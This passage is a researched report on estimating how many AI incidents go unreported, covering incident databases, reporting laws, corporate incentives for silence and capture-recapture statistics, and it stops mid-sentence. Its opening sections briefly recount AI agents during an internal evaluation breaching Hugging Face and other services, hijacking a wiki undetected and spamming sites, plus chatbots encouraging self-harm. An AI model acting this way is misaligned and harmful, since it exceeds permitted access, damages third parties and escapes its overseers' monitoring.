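# Estimating AI harms that companies and governments do not report

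## What counts as an AI incident, and how incidents drop out of the record

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an artificial intelligence system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. Nobody has a complete list of these events. Most of what the public knows about them comes from the press and from the companies and government agencies responsible for the systems. Those companies and agencies often have reasons to keep quiet. Researchers who work with incomplete records in other fields, such as epidemiologists and demographers, have two main ways to estimate a total. They compare how much several incomplete lists overlap (capture-recapture), or they measure how many more events occurred than would be expected without the suspected cause (excess over a baseline). Both methods require a definition of what is being counted and some idea of how cases go missing.

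Disclosures in the summer of 2026 show how much a first count can differ from a later one. On July 16 Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own and had acted in unanticipated ways during an internal evaluation (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that four more public services had been involved, which brought the number of known targets to five by July 30. By late September OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties and was still reviewing past activity, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026).

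Some of that growth came from a more thorough search and some from a change in what was counted. The July figures refer to services that an agent had got into, while the September figure refers to parties that OpenAI had contacted. The activity under review in September included what the company calls "agent spam", which is material that agents post on other people's sites and that someone then has to clean up. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI's running page on the affair, still describes the Hugging Face breach as the most severe case the company has found.

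### Definitions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses the word "incident" only for events that led to actual harm. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists four kinds: harm to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms is a "hazard".

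Other authors define these terms differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts as incidents both harm events and near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. It uses "hazard" for a condition of the system itself, before anything has happened. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of cases, also includes near harms, and it accepts cases that are only alleged.

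A report is a document about an incident, such as a news article or a filing with a regulator. One incident may have fifty reports or none. The undercount is the number of incidents that occurred minus the number in a given record. Both numbers have to use the same stated definition of an incident, and the choice of definition can greatly change the result.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. It estimates that in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024, US users sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. The paper's search of the AIID for that year found two matches, both suicides. The AIID therefore missed nearly all the incidents if every such conversation counts as one. If only deaths count, the undercount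 can't be calculated from this estimate, which doesn't give the total number of deaths.

The 2.4 million figure is a rough estimate. OpenAI had said that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that share to the estimated number of US users of all chatbots, then assumed that about 60% of the responses in 2024 were bad. The 60% comes from OpenAI's tests on "challenging" conversations, so it may well be too high for ordinary ones. But even if the estimate were ten times too large, the undercount on this definition would still be in the hundreds of thousands.

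### The recorded-incidents identity

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes three quantities: how much people use the systems, how often use leads to harm, and how often harm leads to a report. As an identity:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting probability

Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. Multiplying it by the incident rate per unit of exposure gives the true number of incidents. Reporting probability is the chance that an incident of a given kind enters a given record. If *R* is the recorded number and *p* the reporting probability, the undercount is *R*(1/*p* − 1), provided the record holds no duplicates or false entries. At *p* = 0.1, nine incidents are missing for every one on record.

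The invented figures below show one year and two possible versions of the next. In both versions, the recorded count doubles while harm per use halves.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, much wider use | Year 2, more press attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 million | 40 million | 20 million |
| Incidents per million uses | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| True incidents | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Reporting probability | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
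| Recorded incidents | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Undercount | 180 | 360 | 160 |

An observer with only the recorded counts, 20 and then 40, could not tell whether the undercount had doubled or shrunk. Each count depends on three unknowns, so the observer would also need outside data on exposure, harm or reporting.

The self-harm estimates allow a rough version of this exercise with real data. Between 2024 and 2025, the relevant conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and those with a bad response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. Individual cases in the AIID rose from two to six over the same period (the other six matches for 2025 were safety tests and composite stories). The identity then implies that the chance of a bad conversation producing an entry rose about 1.8 times, from 0.8 to 1.5 per million. The 1.8 is very uncertain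 because the counts are so small. It also reflects any change in the chance that a bad conversation ends in an injury, since the database mostly records those that do.

Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than levels because a stable bias cancels out when one period is divided by another. This works only if the probability that an incident is reported stays constant. Press interest in chatbots and suicide may not have been constant between 2024 and 2025, and the people who maintain incident databases also change their methods.

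### Where incidents drop out

In their appendix, Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six filters that an incident must pass through to enter a public database. One example is a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. First, someone has to notice that these residents fare worse than others (detection). Someone then has to trace the refusals to the model, even though the bank's staff or the applicant's finances could explain any single case just as well (attribution). A record of the harm must exist and survive (recording), and must reach a person who reports it (disclosure). A database has to pick up the report (capture), and the report has to fit the database's definition (scope). In the example, none of the victims can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist covers it, and the system goes out of use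 before anyone has formally named the pattern.

Each stage removes a share of the incidents that passed the previous one, so the losses compound. Suppose that someone notices half of all incidents of a certain kind, that half of those get traced to an AI system, and that 40% of the traced cases leave a record that someone discloses. Then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1 of the incidents are disclosed, and the capture and scope stages reduce that share further. Perfect disclosure would raise the result to 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25, so even if everyone obeyed a reporting law, three in four incidents would stay out of the record.

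The chance of inclusion may also vary so much that no actual incident has the average chance of 0.1. Mengesha and colleagues expect a high chance for sudden, dramatic harm to well-resourced English speakers, such as a fatal autonomous vehicle collision that a regulator investigates, and a low chance for slow, diffuse harm to people on the margins. If a tenth of incidents were certain to appear and the rest had no chance, the average would still be 0.1. Incidents with no chance of appearing on any of the lists in use are unlistable, and analyzing those lists alone cannot show how many there are.

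It is useful to sort missing incidents into four groups, by the first point at which each dropped out:

- **Unnoticed.** Nobody saw the harm, or nobody saw it as harm. When OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, no monitoring system caught them and outside researchers made the discovery, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without those researchers the case would still belong here.
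- **Not attributed to AI.** The harm is known, but people put it down to something else, as with a loan applicant who blames the bank.
- **Outside the reporting rule.** The responsible party knows what happened and no rule obliges it to report. California took the view that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold of its AI safety law, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported.
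- **Concealed.** The responsible party knows of the incident and withholds, delays or narrows a report of it, for instance because it fears a fine.

The last two groups overlap, since a company can keep quiet about an event it had no duty to report. New legal duties can shrink both groups, but they do little about harm that nobody has noticed or traced to an AI system.

### How the public databases gather cases

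The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on volunteers. Anyone may submit a case, and human editors decide which ones to include. The guidance for submitters is "When in doubt of whether an event qualifies as an incident, please submit it!" Most submissions are news articles, and most contributors send in what they happen to read, though some run keyword searches and alerts. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AIID held 1,460 incidents from 5,866 submissions. Its leaderboard credits one editor, Daniel Atherton, with 3,336 submissions, or about 57% of the 5,866. The recorded count could therefore rise or fall with one person's working hours, even if the number of actual incidents stayed the same.

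Wei and Heim describe the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC), like the AIID, as a voluntary, crowdsourced database whose operators filter public submissions before publishing them.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is mostly automatic, as described in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news intelligence service, Event Registry, processes over 150,000 articles a day and clusters those about the same event. A small language model screens the clusters tagged with AI concepts and removes events that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards, and a larger model classifies the rest. The models then classify each article separately, and the event receives the majority label. Finally, the system compares the new event with the ten most similar ones already in the AIM and merges any that match. The OECD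 replaced older machine-learning methods with this procedure in November 2024 and has been relabelling earlier cases to match, so a jump in the series around that date would need careful interpretation.

The AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. It therefore counts some incidents more than once and misses others. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matches in it for their self-harm question in 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general trend stories. They still consider such databases a reasonable lower bound for most harms because so much goes unreported. The deduplicated count is the safer lower bound, because the raw count is too high unless the missing cases outnumber the repeats.

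### Who must report, and whether the public sees it

US law does not broadly require AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models, as Merken and Scarcella explained in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (September 2026). Other rules cover some events. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, every state has a data-breach law, and separate federal rules cover the reporting of automated-vehicle crashes. If a model behaves alarmingly in a test, but there is no breach and no harm to consumers or investors, the developer may not have to report it.

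The European Union's AI Act has two separate reporting channels. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One difficulty is that the duties apply only once a model is on the market, as The Next Web noted, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the breach was an internal one it never released.

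Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, and reports under it go to national authorities. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary of the Commission's draft guidance, a serious incident is one that leads directly or indirectly to any of four outcomes, including death or serious harm to a person. For fundamental rights, only significant interference on a large scale is reportable under the draft, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. One discriminatory refusal of a loan could therefore count as an incident for the OECD without anyone having to report it. The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". Mengesha and colleagues observe that neither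 channel comes with a mandate to publish the reports.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models (the largest general-purpose ones) to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). They have 15 days, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. Members of the public can also file reports through a confidential portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The state may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other agencies, but the reports are exempt from its public records law, according to DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

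New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so as of December 2026 it has produced no compulsory reports. Frontier developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and those reports will also be exempt from public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, with nobody hurt, would not qualify. A new office, DIGIT, runs the registration portal and will oversee the reporting, and the state's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

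Confidentiality matters as much as the thresholds in estimating the undercount, because outsiders cannot compare the official reports with the AIID to see which incidents appear in both. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes a secure channel for states to exchange these reports, which would help regulators more than researchers. In November 2026, California published recommendations to expand incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but they are not yet law.

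## Why responsible parties stay silent, and how silence distorts the data

A company whose AI system has caused harm often has more to lose than to gain by reporting it. McGregor, who founded the AIID, hoped that companies would contribute their own cases, but eight years later this has mostly not happened (*Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, 2026). He attributes this mainly to liability. A person who sues for damages has to establish a harm, and an incident report is a written account of one. The plaintiff's lawyers can demand these reports before trial (legal discovery), so the companies that best understand a failure have good reason not to write it down. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 other lawsuits awaited the result.

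Many companies keep what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws. A company may therefore have a record of a harm that nobody there has labelled as one. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. That could make products safer, but it would not add to the public record.

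Executives may also want to protect the share price. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, studied attacks on listed US companies. Companies whose top executives held a lot of stock relative to their salaries withheld 23 of 69 attacks, while the others withheld 15 of 64. That gap could be due to chance, but only the first group tended to withhold its more severe attacks. In a follow-up, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading before withheld attacks came to light, and less where state law clearly required a report.

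A report can also prompt an investigation or a fine, embarrass the company, or help its competitors. An AI laboratory that describes what went wrong in an internal test may reveal what an unreleased model can do.

Governments have their own reasons not to collect or disclose data on AI harms. McGregor argues that collecting this data is politically harder than collecting data on security flaws, because it could increase the liabilities of powerful companies. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define kinds of incident and create a path to federal reporting. When an agency runs the faulty system itself, it faces compensation claims and public embarrassment, and it often controls the records that would prove the fault.

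Responsible parties sometimes have better reasons for silence. Publishing a security flaw before fixing it helps attackers. Sony gave this reason for its short delay in disclosing a 2011 breach of 77 million PlayStation accounts. Investigators may not yet know what happened. A full account of a chatbot's part in a suicide could expose the dead person's private conversations. An organization may also be honestly unsure whether an event is reportable. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that reporting rules explicitly cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also proposes trying out "safe harbors", legal protections meant to encourage early and candid reports.

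Outsiders usually cannot check which reason applies. Amir and colleagues therefore ignored stated reasons and counted an attack as withheld if the company had known about it for at least two days before an outsider discovered it. They got similar results with thresholds of 14, 21 and 30 days. The length of the silence affects the undercount more than the reason does, because a case that a company reports after a month's investigation is missing from the data only for that month.

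### What an outsider should infer from silence

Early economic theory predicted that companies would disclose nearly everything. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analysed sellers who know more than buyers do. In Milgrom's model, buyers assume that anything a seller withholds is unfavourable.

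Suppose that five AI companies had 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 incidents last year. Everyone knows these five numbers, but only the company itself knows which one is its own. Companies can stay silent but cannot lie. If all five stay silent, outsiders assume the average, 20, for each. The companies with 0 and 10 look worse than they are, so they disclose. The average among the other three is now 30, so the company with 20 discloses too. That leaves an average of 35, so the company with 30 also discloses. Outsiders can then infer that the silent company had 40.

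Economists call this unravelling. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* notes that it requires disclosures to be truthful and free of cost. It also requires an audience that is suspicious of silence. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested it in a laboratory game, described in Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is*. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and receivers were not suspicious enough of silence.

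Even when outsiders are suspicious, unravelling stops if they don't know whether the company has anything to disclose. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) analyses this case. A company with no incidents usually can't prove it, so a company hiding an incident can pass for one that has had none.

The invented figures below follow the version of Dye's model that Amir and colleagues applied to cyberattacks. Each of 100 companies has either one incident or none. An incident, once known, lowers the company's share price by between 0 and 10%, with every loss in that range equally likely. Investors can't see incidents, so they mark down every silent company by the average loss among silent companies.

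| | Incidents less common | Incidents common | Incidents very common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with an incident | 28 | 60 | 80 |
| Largest loss a company will disclose | 1.4% | 3.3% | 5% |
| Incidents disclosed | 4 | 20 | 40 |
| Incidents withheld | 24 | 40 | 40 |
| Silent companies, with or without an incident | 96 | 80 | 60 |
| Chance that a silent company is hiding an incident | 25% | 50% | 67% |

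In the middle column, the 20 companies with losses below 3.3% disclose them. The other 40 companies that had incidents stay silent, as do the 40 that had none. The withheld losses average 6.7%, or 3.3% when spread over all 80 silent companies. A company with a loss under 3.3% therefore does better by disclosing it than by taking the markdown, and a company with a larger loss does better by staying silent, so no company has a reason to switch.

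In this case, an outsider should start with a 60% chance that a given company had an incident and lower it only to 50% if the company says nothing. In the first column, silence lowers the chance from 28% to 25%. Silence is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened, and the incidents that companies keep quiet about are worse than average. As the share of companies with an incident approaches 100%, the result approaches full disclosure, as in Grossman and Milgrom.

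*How often do managers withhold information?* (Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic, 2020) estimates the corresponding quantities for company earnings forecasts. In its model, managers are unable to disclose 35% of the time, and when they do have information, they withhold it 17% of the time. Out of 100 cases, managers are therefore silent in 46, made up of 35 in which they are unable to disclose and about 11 in which they withhold information, or 24% of the silent cases. There is no reason to expect the same percentage for AI incidents, because investors expect a forecast every year, whereas nobody knows when to expect an AI incident.

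The table leaves out two things that matter for AI. Dye's model assumes that outsiders never discover a withheld loss on their own, although journalists and security researchers sometimes do. It also treats what companies know as fixed, although a company can choose how hard to look. If a law requires a company to report every harm it finds, the company has a reason to search less, and it could fail to notice some incidents that it would otherwise have found and concealed.

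### What companies put in their securities filings

US securities law requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to publicly describe their material risks from AI, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared those descriptions with AI incidents that had already become public.

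The researchers began with 9,001 distinct incidents from the AIID, the AIAAIC and the OECD's AIM. Only 2,230 involved a company registered with the SEC, and 1,901 of those had the necessary filings both before and after the incident. The researchers used language models to sort both the incidents and passages from 18,229 filings by 328 companies into the same 24 types of risk. On samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages, the main model agreed closely with a human coder. They then checked whether each company had named the relevant type of risk before the incident, and whether it did so in its next filing or reported the incident itself.

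In 950 incidents, half of the total, the company did not name the risk type before or after the incident. It named the risk type both before and after in 845 cases, only after in 99, and only before in seven. Companies reported the incident itself in a filing in 33 cases, or 1.7%.

Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, in which a system makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack. They covered it for only 2% of what the paper calls social system harms, which include disinformation and the concentration of power. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of harm that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already warned of in its filings. That same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and Alphabet named no matching risk in any filing before or after.

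None of this proves concealment or a breach of the law. Companies have to disclose only material risks, and a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in a company of Alphabet's size. Allmendinger and colleagues say they do not treat missing disclosures as violations. The 50% is also not an estimate of the undercount, because all 1,901 incidents were already in a public database. The figure depends on how finely the risks are divided. It falls to 42% with seven broad categories instead of 24 types, and to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts.

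The 1.7% is more useful here because it means that a researcher who listed these companies' AI incidents from securities filings alone would miss more than 98% of those already public. Some companies may have acknowledged incidents elsewhere, such as in press statements, which the figure does not count.

### Inferring hidden events from share prices

Amir and colleagues used cyberattacks that outsiders had exposed to try to learn about the ones that companies hide. Listed companies had disclosed about 300 cyberattacks from 2010 to 2015. That seemed few compared with the more than 20,000 data breaches that Verizon, a telecommunications company, had counted across the US private sector, though many of those were probably at unlisted companies. The researchers collected 276 attacks on 156 listed companies. The companies had disclosed 143 of the attacks and withheld 47 until an outsider discovered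 them. Outsiders also discovered the other 86, which the companies described as immaterial.

| | Disclosed | Withheld, then discovered |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in share price, about three days | −0.33% | −1.47% |
| Average change in share price, about a month | −0.72% | −3.56% |
| Damage by the company's own estimate, as a share of market value | 0.62% | 1.81% |
| Severity on an index from 0 to 10 | 4.32 | 4.92 |

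The price changes are relative to the market as a whole. The fall after disclosed attacks was too small to distinguish from zero. The last two rows also suggest that companies withhold worse attacks, but this evidence is weaker because the damage figures come from attacks on only 32 companies and neither difference is significant at the 5% level.

From the price changes the researchers worked out how suspicious investors have to be before a company discloses. In Dye's model, the largest loss that a company will disclose equals the chance that a silent company is hiding something multiplied by the average hidden loss. The average withheld-then-discovered loss stands in for the hidden one. The largest disclosed loss isn't directly observable, but if disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and that maximum, it is twice their average. This gives:

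chance that a silent company is hiding an attack = 2 × average disclosed loss ÷ average withheld loss

The monthly figures give 2 × 0.72 ÷ 3.56, or 40%, and the three-day figures give 45%. Without the assumption that losses are evenly spread, the monthly minimum is 20%, and the companies' own damage estimates give 69%.

The 40% is the level of suspicion at which, in the model, a company finds it worthwhile to disclose. It is not the share of attacks that companies hide, and the two can differ a lot. In the middle column of the earlier table, disclosed losses average 1.67% and withheld ones 6.67%, so the formula correctly gives a 50% chance that a silent company is hiding something. But companies in that column hide 40 of 60 incidents, or 67%.

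The method's main weakness is that it uses exposed attacks to represent those that nobody has exposed. The researchers corrected for this statistically and found similar price effects, but they had no direct data on attacks that remained hidden. The price falls may also include a penalty for hiding the attack, in which case, as the researchers acknowledge, 40% is too low. When they tested for this penalty, they found an extra fall of about 2.3% for withholding in one regression but none in another, which used differences between state laws to isolate the effect.

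The paper's breakdown by severity looks unreliable. It puts the chance of withholding at 99.7% for the most severe attacks and 53.7% for the least severe. To get these figures, the researchers added the estimated effects of disclosed and withheld attacks, although their regression measures each against the immaterial group. Without that addition, the figure for the most severe attacks would be about 117%, which is impossible for a probability.

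In *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, Foerderer and Schuetz (2022) found that companies tend to announce data breaches, especially severe ones, on busy news days. The median loss in market value was $347 million on a day with average news and $85 million on a much busier one. Although the paper doesn't directly respond to Amir and colleagues, its results suggest that price falls after voluntary disclosures are small partly because companies choose when to announce. Some of the gap in price falls between disclosed and withheld attacks may therefore have little to do with severity.

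Applying the method to AI would be even harder, because it needs listed companies and incidents large enough to move a share price. Allmendinger and colleagues had to leave out private companies, including OpenAI, which they link to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. For a company as large as Alphabet, the effect of one chatbot failure would probably be too small to distinguish from ordinary price movements.

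### Why a single multiplier fails

Researchers can use the share of incidents reported in one well-studied setting to scale up every other count only if the reporting probability is the same everywhere or the mix of incidents never changes.

The securities data show how badly a single multiplier can fail. Suppose the filings were the only record, and an incident appeared in it whenever a filing covered its risk type. Filings cover about half of the incidents overall, so the multiplier would be about 2. The record would include 533 system failures, which gives an estimate of 1,066, but the databases list 796. It would include only four social system harms, which gives an estimate of eight, but the databases list 169.

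The probability of disclosure also changes over time. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the share of incidents whose risk type went undisclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. In the invented example, incidents rise from 28 in the first column to 80 in the last, while disclosures rise from 4 to 40. The true number of incidents therefore falls from seven times the disclosed number to twice that number. Someone who multiplied the last column's disclosures by seven would estimate 280 incidents instead of 80.

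The chance of being found out also affects whether companies disclose. In the cyberattack study, an average of about 14 financial analysts followed the companies that disclosed attacks, compared with about 10 for those that withheld them. Companies incorporated in states with stricter reporting laws withheld 11.8% of attacks, compared with 19.0% for other companies. The researchers also estimated that about 38% of attacks in the information industry had become publicly known, roughly eight times the average for all industries.

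Liability can discourage companies from disclosing cyberattacks or push them to disclose. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the researchers' summary of their study, says fear of lawsuits is probably the real reason for most non-disclosure. Yet companies in high-tech industries, which face more lawsuits, were more likely to disclose. Being caught hiding an attack may cost them more, or they may simply be better at detecting attacks.

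Severity and the risk of exposure can also have opposing effects. Let *d* be the chance that a company discloses an incident, and *f* the chance that outsiders find it if the company doesn't. The incident then becomes public with probability *d* + (1 − *d*)*f*. The values below are again invented.

| | *d* | *f* | Chance of becoming public | Correct multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor fault | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
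| Serious failure inside a company | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.145 | 6.9 |
| Fatal crash on a public road | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.02 |

The company readily discloses the crash because it expects others to find out anyway. The serious internal failure is the hardest to see, even though it is worse than the minor fault. If 100 serious internal failures replaced 100 minor faults, the number of recorded incidents would fall from 43 to about 15, while the actual number of incidents would stay the same and the harm would increase.

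## Capture-recapture: estimating a total from overlapping lists

Capture-recapture estimates the reporting probability by checking how many incidents on one list also appear on another. Ecologists have long used the method to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. Other researchers have since applied it to disease cases, war deaths and migrants lost at sea. When they have several lists, they often call it multiple systems estimation.

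### The two-list estimate

Suppose that a company's internal list contains 120 AI incidents from one year, and that a list compiled from press reports contains 80. Forty incidents appear on both lists, so the two lists together contain 120 + 80 − 40 = 160 distinct incidents. (These figures are invented.)

Half of the press incidents, 40 of 80, are also on the company's list. If the press incidents are typical in this respect, the company has listed half of all incidents. It has listed 120, so the total is 240, and 80 incidents are on neither list.

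In general, let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the sizes of the two lists, *m* the number of incidents on both, and *N* the unknown total. The company's reporting probability is *n*₁/*N*, and the share of press incidents that the company also listed, *m*/*n*₂, is an estimate of it. Setting the two equal gives:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 120 × 80 / 40 = 240

This formula tends to come out too high when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer at all when the overlap is zero. Chapman's correction fixes most of this by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end:

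*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1 = 121 × 81 / 41 − 1 ≈ 238

The usual 95% interval around that figure runs from about 197 to 279. It accounts only for chance in which incidents reached each list, not for error from the method's assumptions being wrong, which can be much larger.

### What the estimate assumes

The two lists must draw on the same fixed set of incidents, which statisticians call a closed population. Suppose 240 incidents happen every year at an even rate, and the company lists half of them and the press a third. If both lists covered the same year, they would share 40 incidents. But suppose the company's list covers January to December 2025 and the press list covers July 2025 to June 2026. The lists still contain 120 and 80 incidents, but only those from the second half of 2025 can be on both, so the overlap falls to 20. The estimate becomes 120 × 80 / 20 = 480, although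 only 360 incidents happened in the whole 18 months. Lists that define an incident differently can inflate the estimate in the same way.

Researchers also have to match the records correctly. A company's engineers and a newspaper may describe the same event so differently that nobody recognises it as one event. If a researcher misses ten of the 40 matches, the estimate rises to 320, while ten false matches would lower it to 192. Records of events that never happened raise the estimate by more than the number of false records. If 20 of the press-only entries are false, the correct calculation is 120 × 60 / 40 = 180, so the false entries have added 60 incidents to the estimate.

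Another assumption is that all incidents have the same chance of getting onto a given list. (If the lists are otherwise independent, it's enough for this to hold for one of them.) The next table has the same list totals but two kinds of incident, and the conspicuous ones are more likely to get onto both lists.

| | All incidents | On company list | On press list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 100 | 70 | 50 | 35 |
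| Obscure | 300 | 50 | 30 | 5 |
| Total | 400 | 120 | 80 | 40 |

The formula gives the correct total for each kind of incident: 70 × 50 / 35 = 100, and 50 × 30 / 5 = 300. For the bottom row, which combines them, it gives 240, which is 160 too few. A researcher who can tell the two kinds apart can estimate each separately and add the results, which is called stratification. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) describes this as one of the two main approaches in the field. Researchers measure every feature that affects an incident's chance of being listed, and assume that the lists are independent among incidents that share those features. The other approach is to collect more lists. Neither approach helps with incidents that have no chance of reaching any of the lists.

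Finally, the lists must be independent, meaning that being on one doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other. This assumption fails if journalists find incidents in the company's disclosures, or if the company logs incidents because it saw them in the news. Either increases the overlap, which makes the estimate too low. If journalists skip incidents that the company has already published, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

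*Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data with Heterogeneity* (Bhuyan and Chatterjee, 2022) distinguishes this direct influence of one list on another from differences between the cases themselves. Either can make the lists dependent. With only two lists, we can't tell which is causing the dependence, because copying between lists could produce the same counts of 120, 80 and 40 as the mixture of conspicuous and obscure incidents.

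### How much dependence matters

The odds ratio, θ, measures dependence between two lists. Let *n*₁₁ be the number of incidents on both lists (40 in the example), *n*₁₀ the number on the company's list only (80), *n*₀₁ the number on the press list only (40), and *n*₀₀ the unknown number on neither.

Among incidents on the press list, the odds of also being on the company's list are *n*₁₁ to *n*₀₁, or 40 to 40. Among incidents not on the press list, the odds are *n*₁₀ to *n*₀₀, or 80 to an unknown number. θ is the first odds divided by the second. Rearranging gives the missing number:

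*n*₀₀ = θ × *n*₁₀ × *n*₀₁ / *n*₁₁ = θ × 80

| θ | Meaning | On neither list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Being on one list halves the odds of being on the other | 40 | 200 |
| 1 | The lists are independent | 80 | 240 |
| 3 | Being on one list triples the odds of being on the other | 240 | 400 |
| 10 | Being on one list multiplies those odds by ten | 800 | 960 |

All four rows fit the observed counts equally well, because θ depends on the one number nobody has observed. The mixture of conspicuous and obscure incidents has a θ of exactly 3.

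Real lists can be even more dependent. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* (Carter, Williams and colleagues, 2011) compared death records from civil registries, health centres and churches in six municipalities. Several health offices sent death certificates directly to the registry, and some health centres relied on the registry's monthly reports. The odds ratio between the registry and health centre lists was 14.7. With that much dependence, the total in the company and press example would be about 1,340.

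### Three or more lists

With a third list, researchers can estimate some of this dependence. Suppose a regulator has a list of 100 incidents, 60 of which are on neither of the first two lists. The number of distinct incidents then rises from 160 to 220.

| | Company and press | Company only | Press only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the regulator's list | 10 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Not on the regulator's list | 30 | 60 | 30 | unknown |

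The first row is complete, so a researcher can calculate the odds ratio between the company's list and the press list for those 100 incidents. It is 10 × 60 / (20 × 10) = 3. If the same ratio holds in the second row, the unknown number is 3 × 60 × 30 / 30 = 180, and the total is 220 + 180 = 400.

Researchers usually do this calculation with a log-linear model, in which the logarithm of the expected count in each cell is a sum of terms. With three lists, there is one term for the overall level, one for the size of each list, one for the dependence between each pair of lists, and one for how each pair's dependence changes with the third list. That makes eight terms, but only seven counts are observed, so researchers usually set the last term to zero, an assumption called "no highest-order interaction". With three lists, it means that the odds ratio between any two is the same whether or not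 an incident is on the third, as in the calculation above.

Researchers can also leave out some of the pair terms. A simpler model gives a more precise estimate, but a biased one if the omitted dependence is real. The Bohol study recorded 8,075 distinct deaths between 2002 and 2007. Four of its eight models gave these results:

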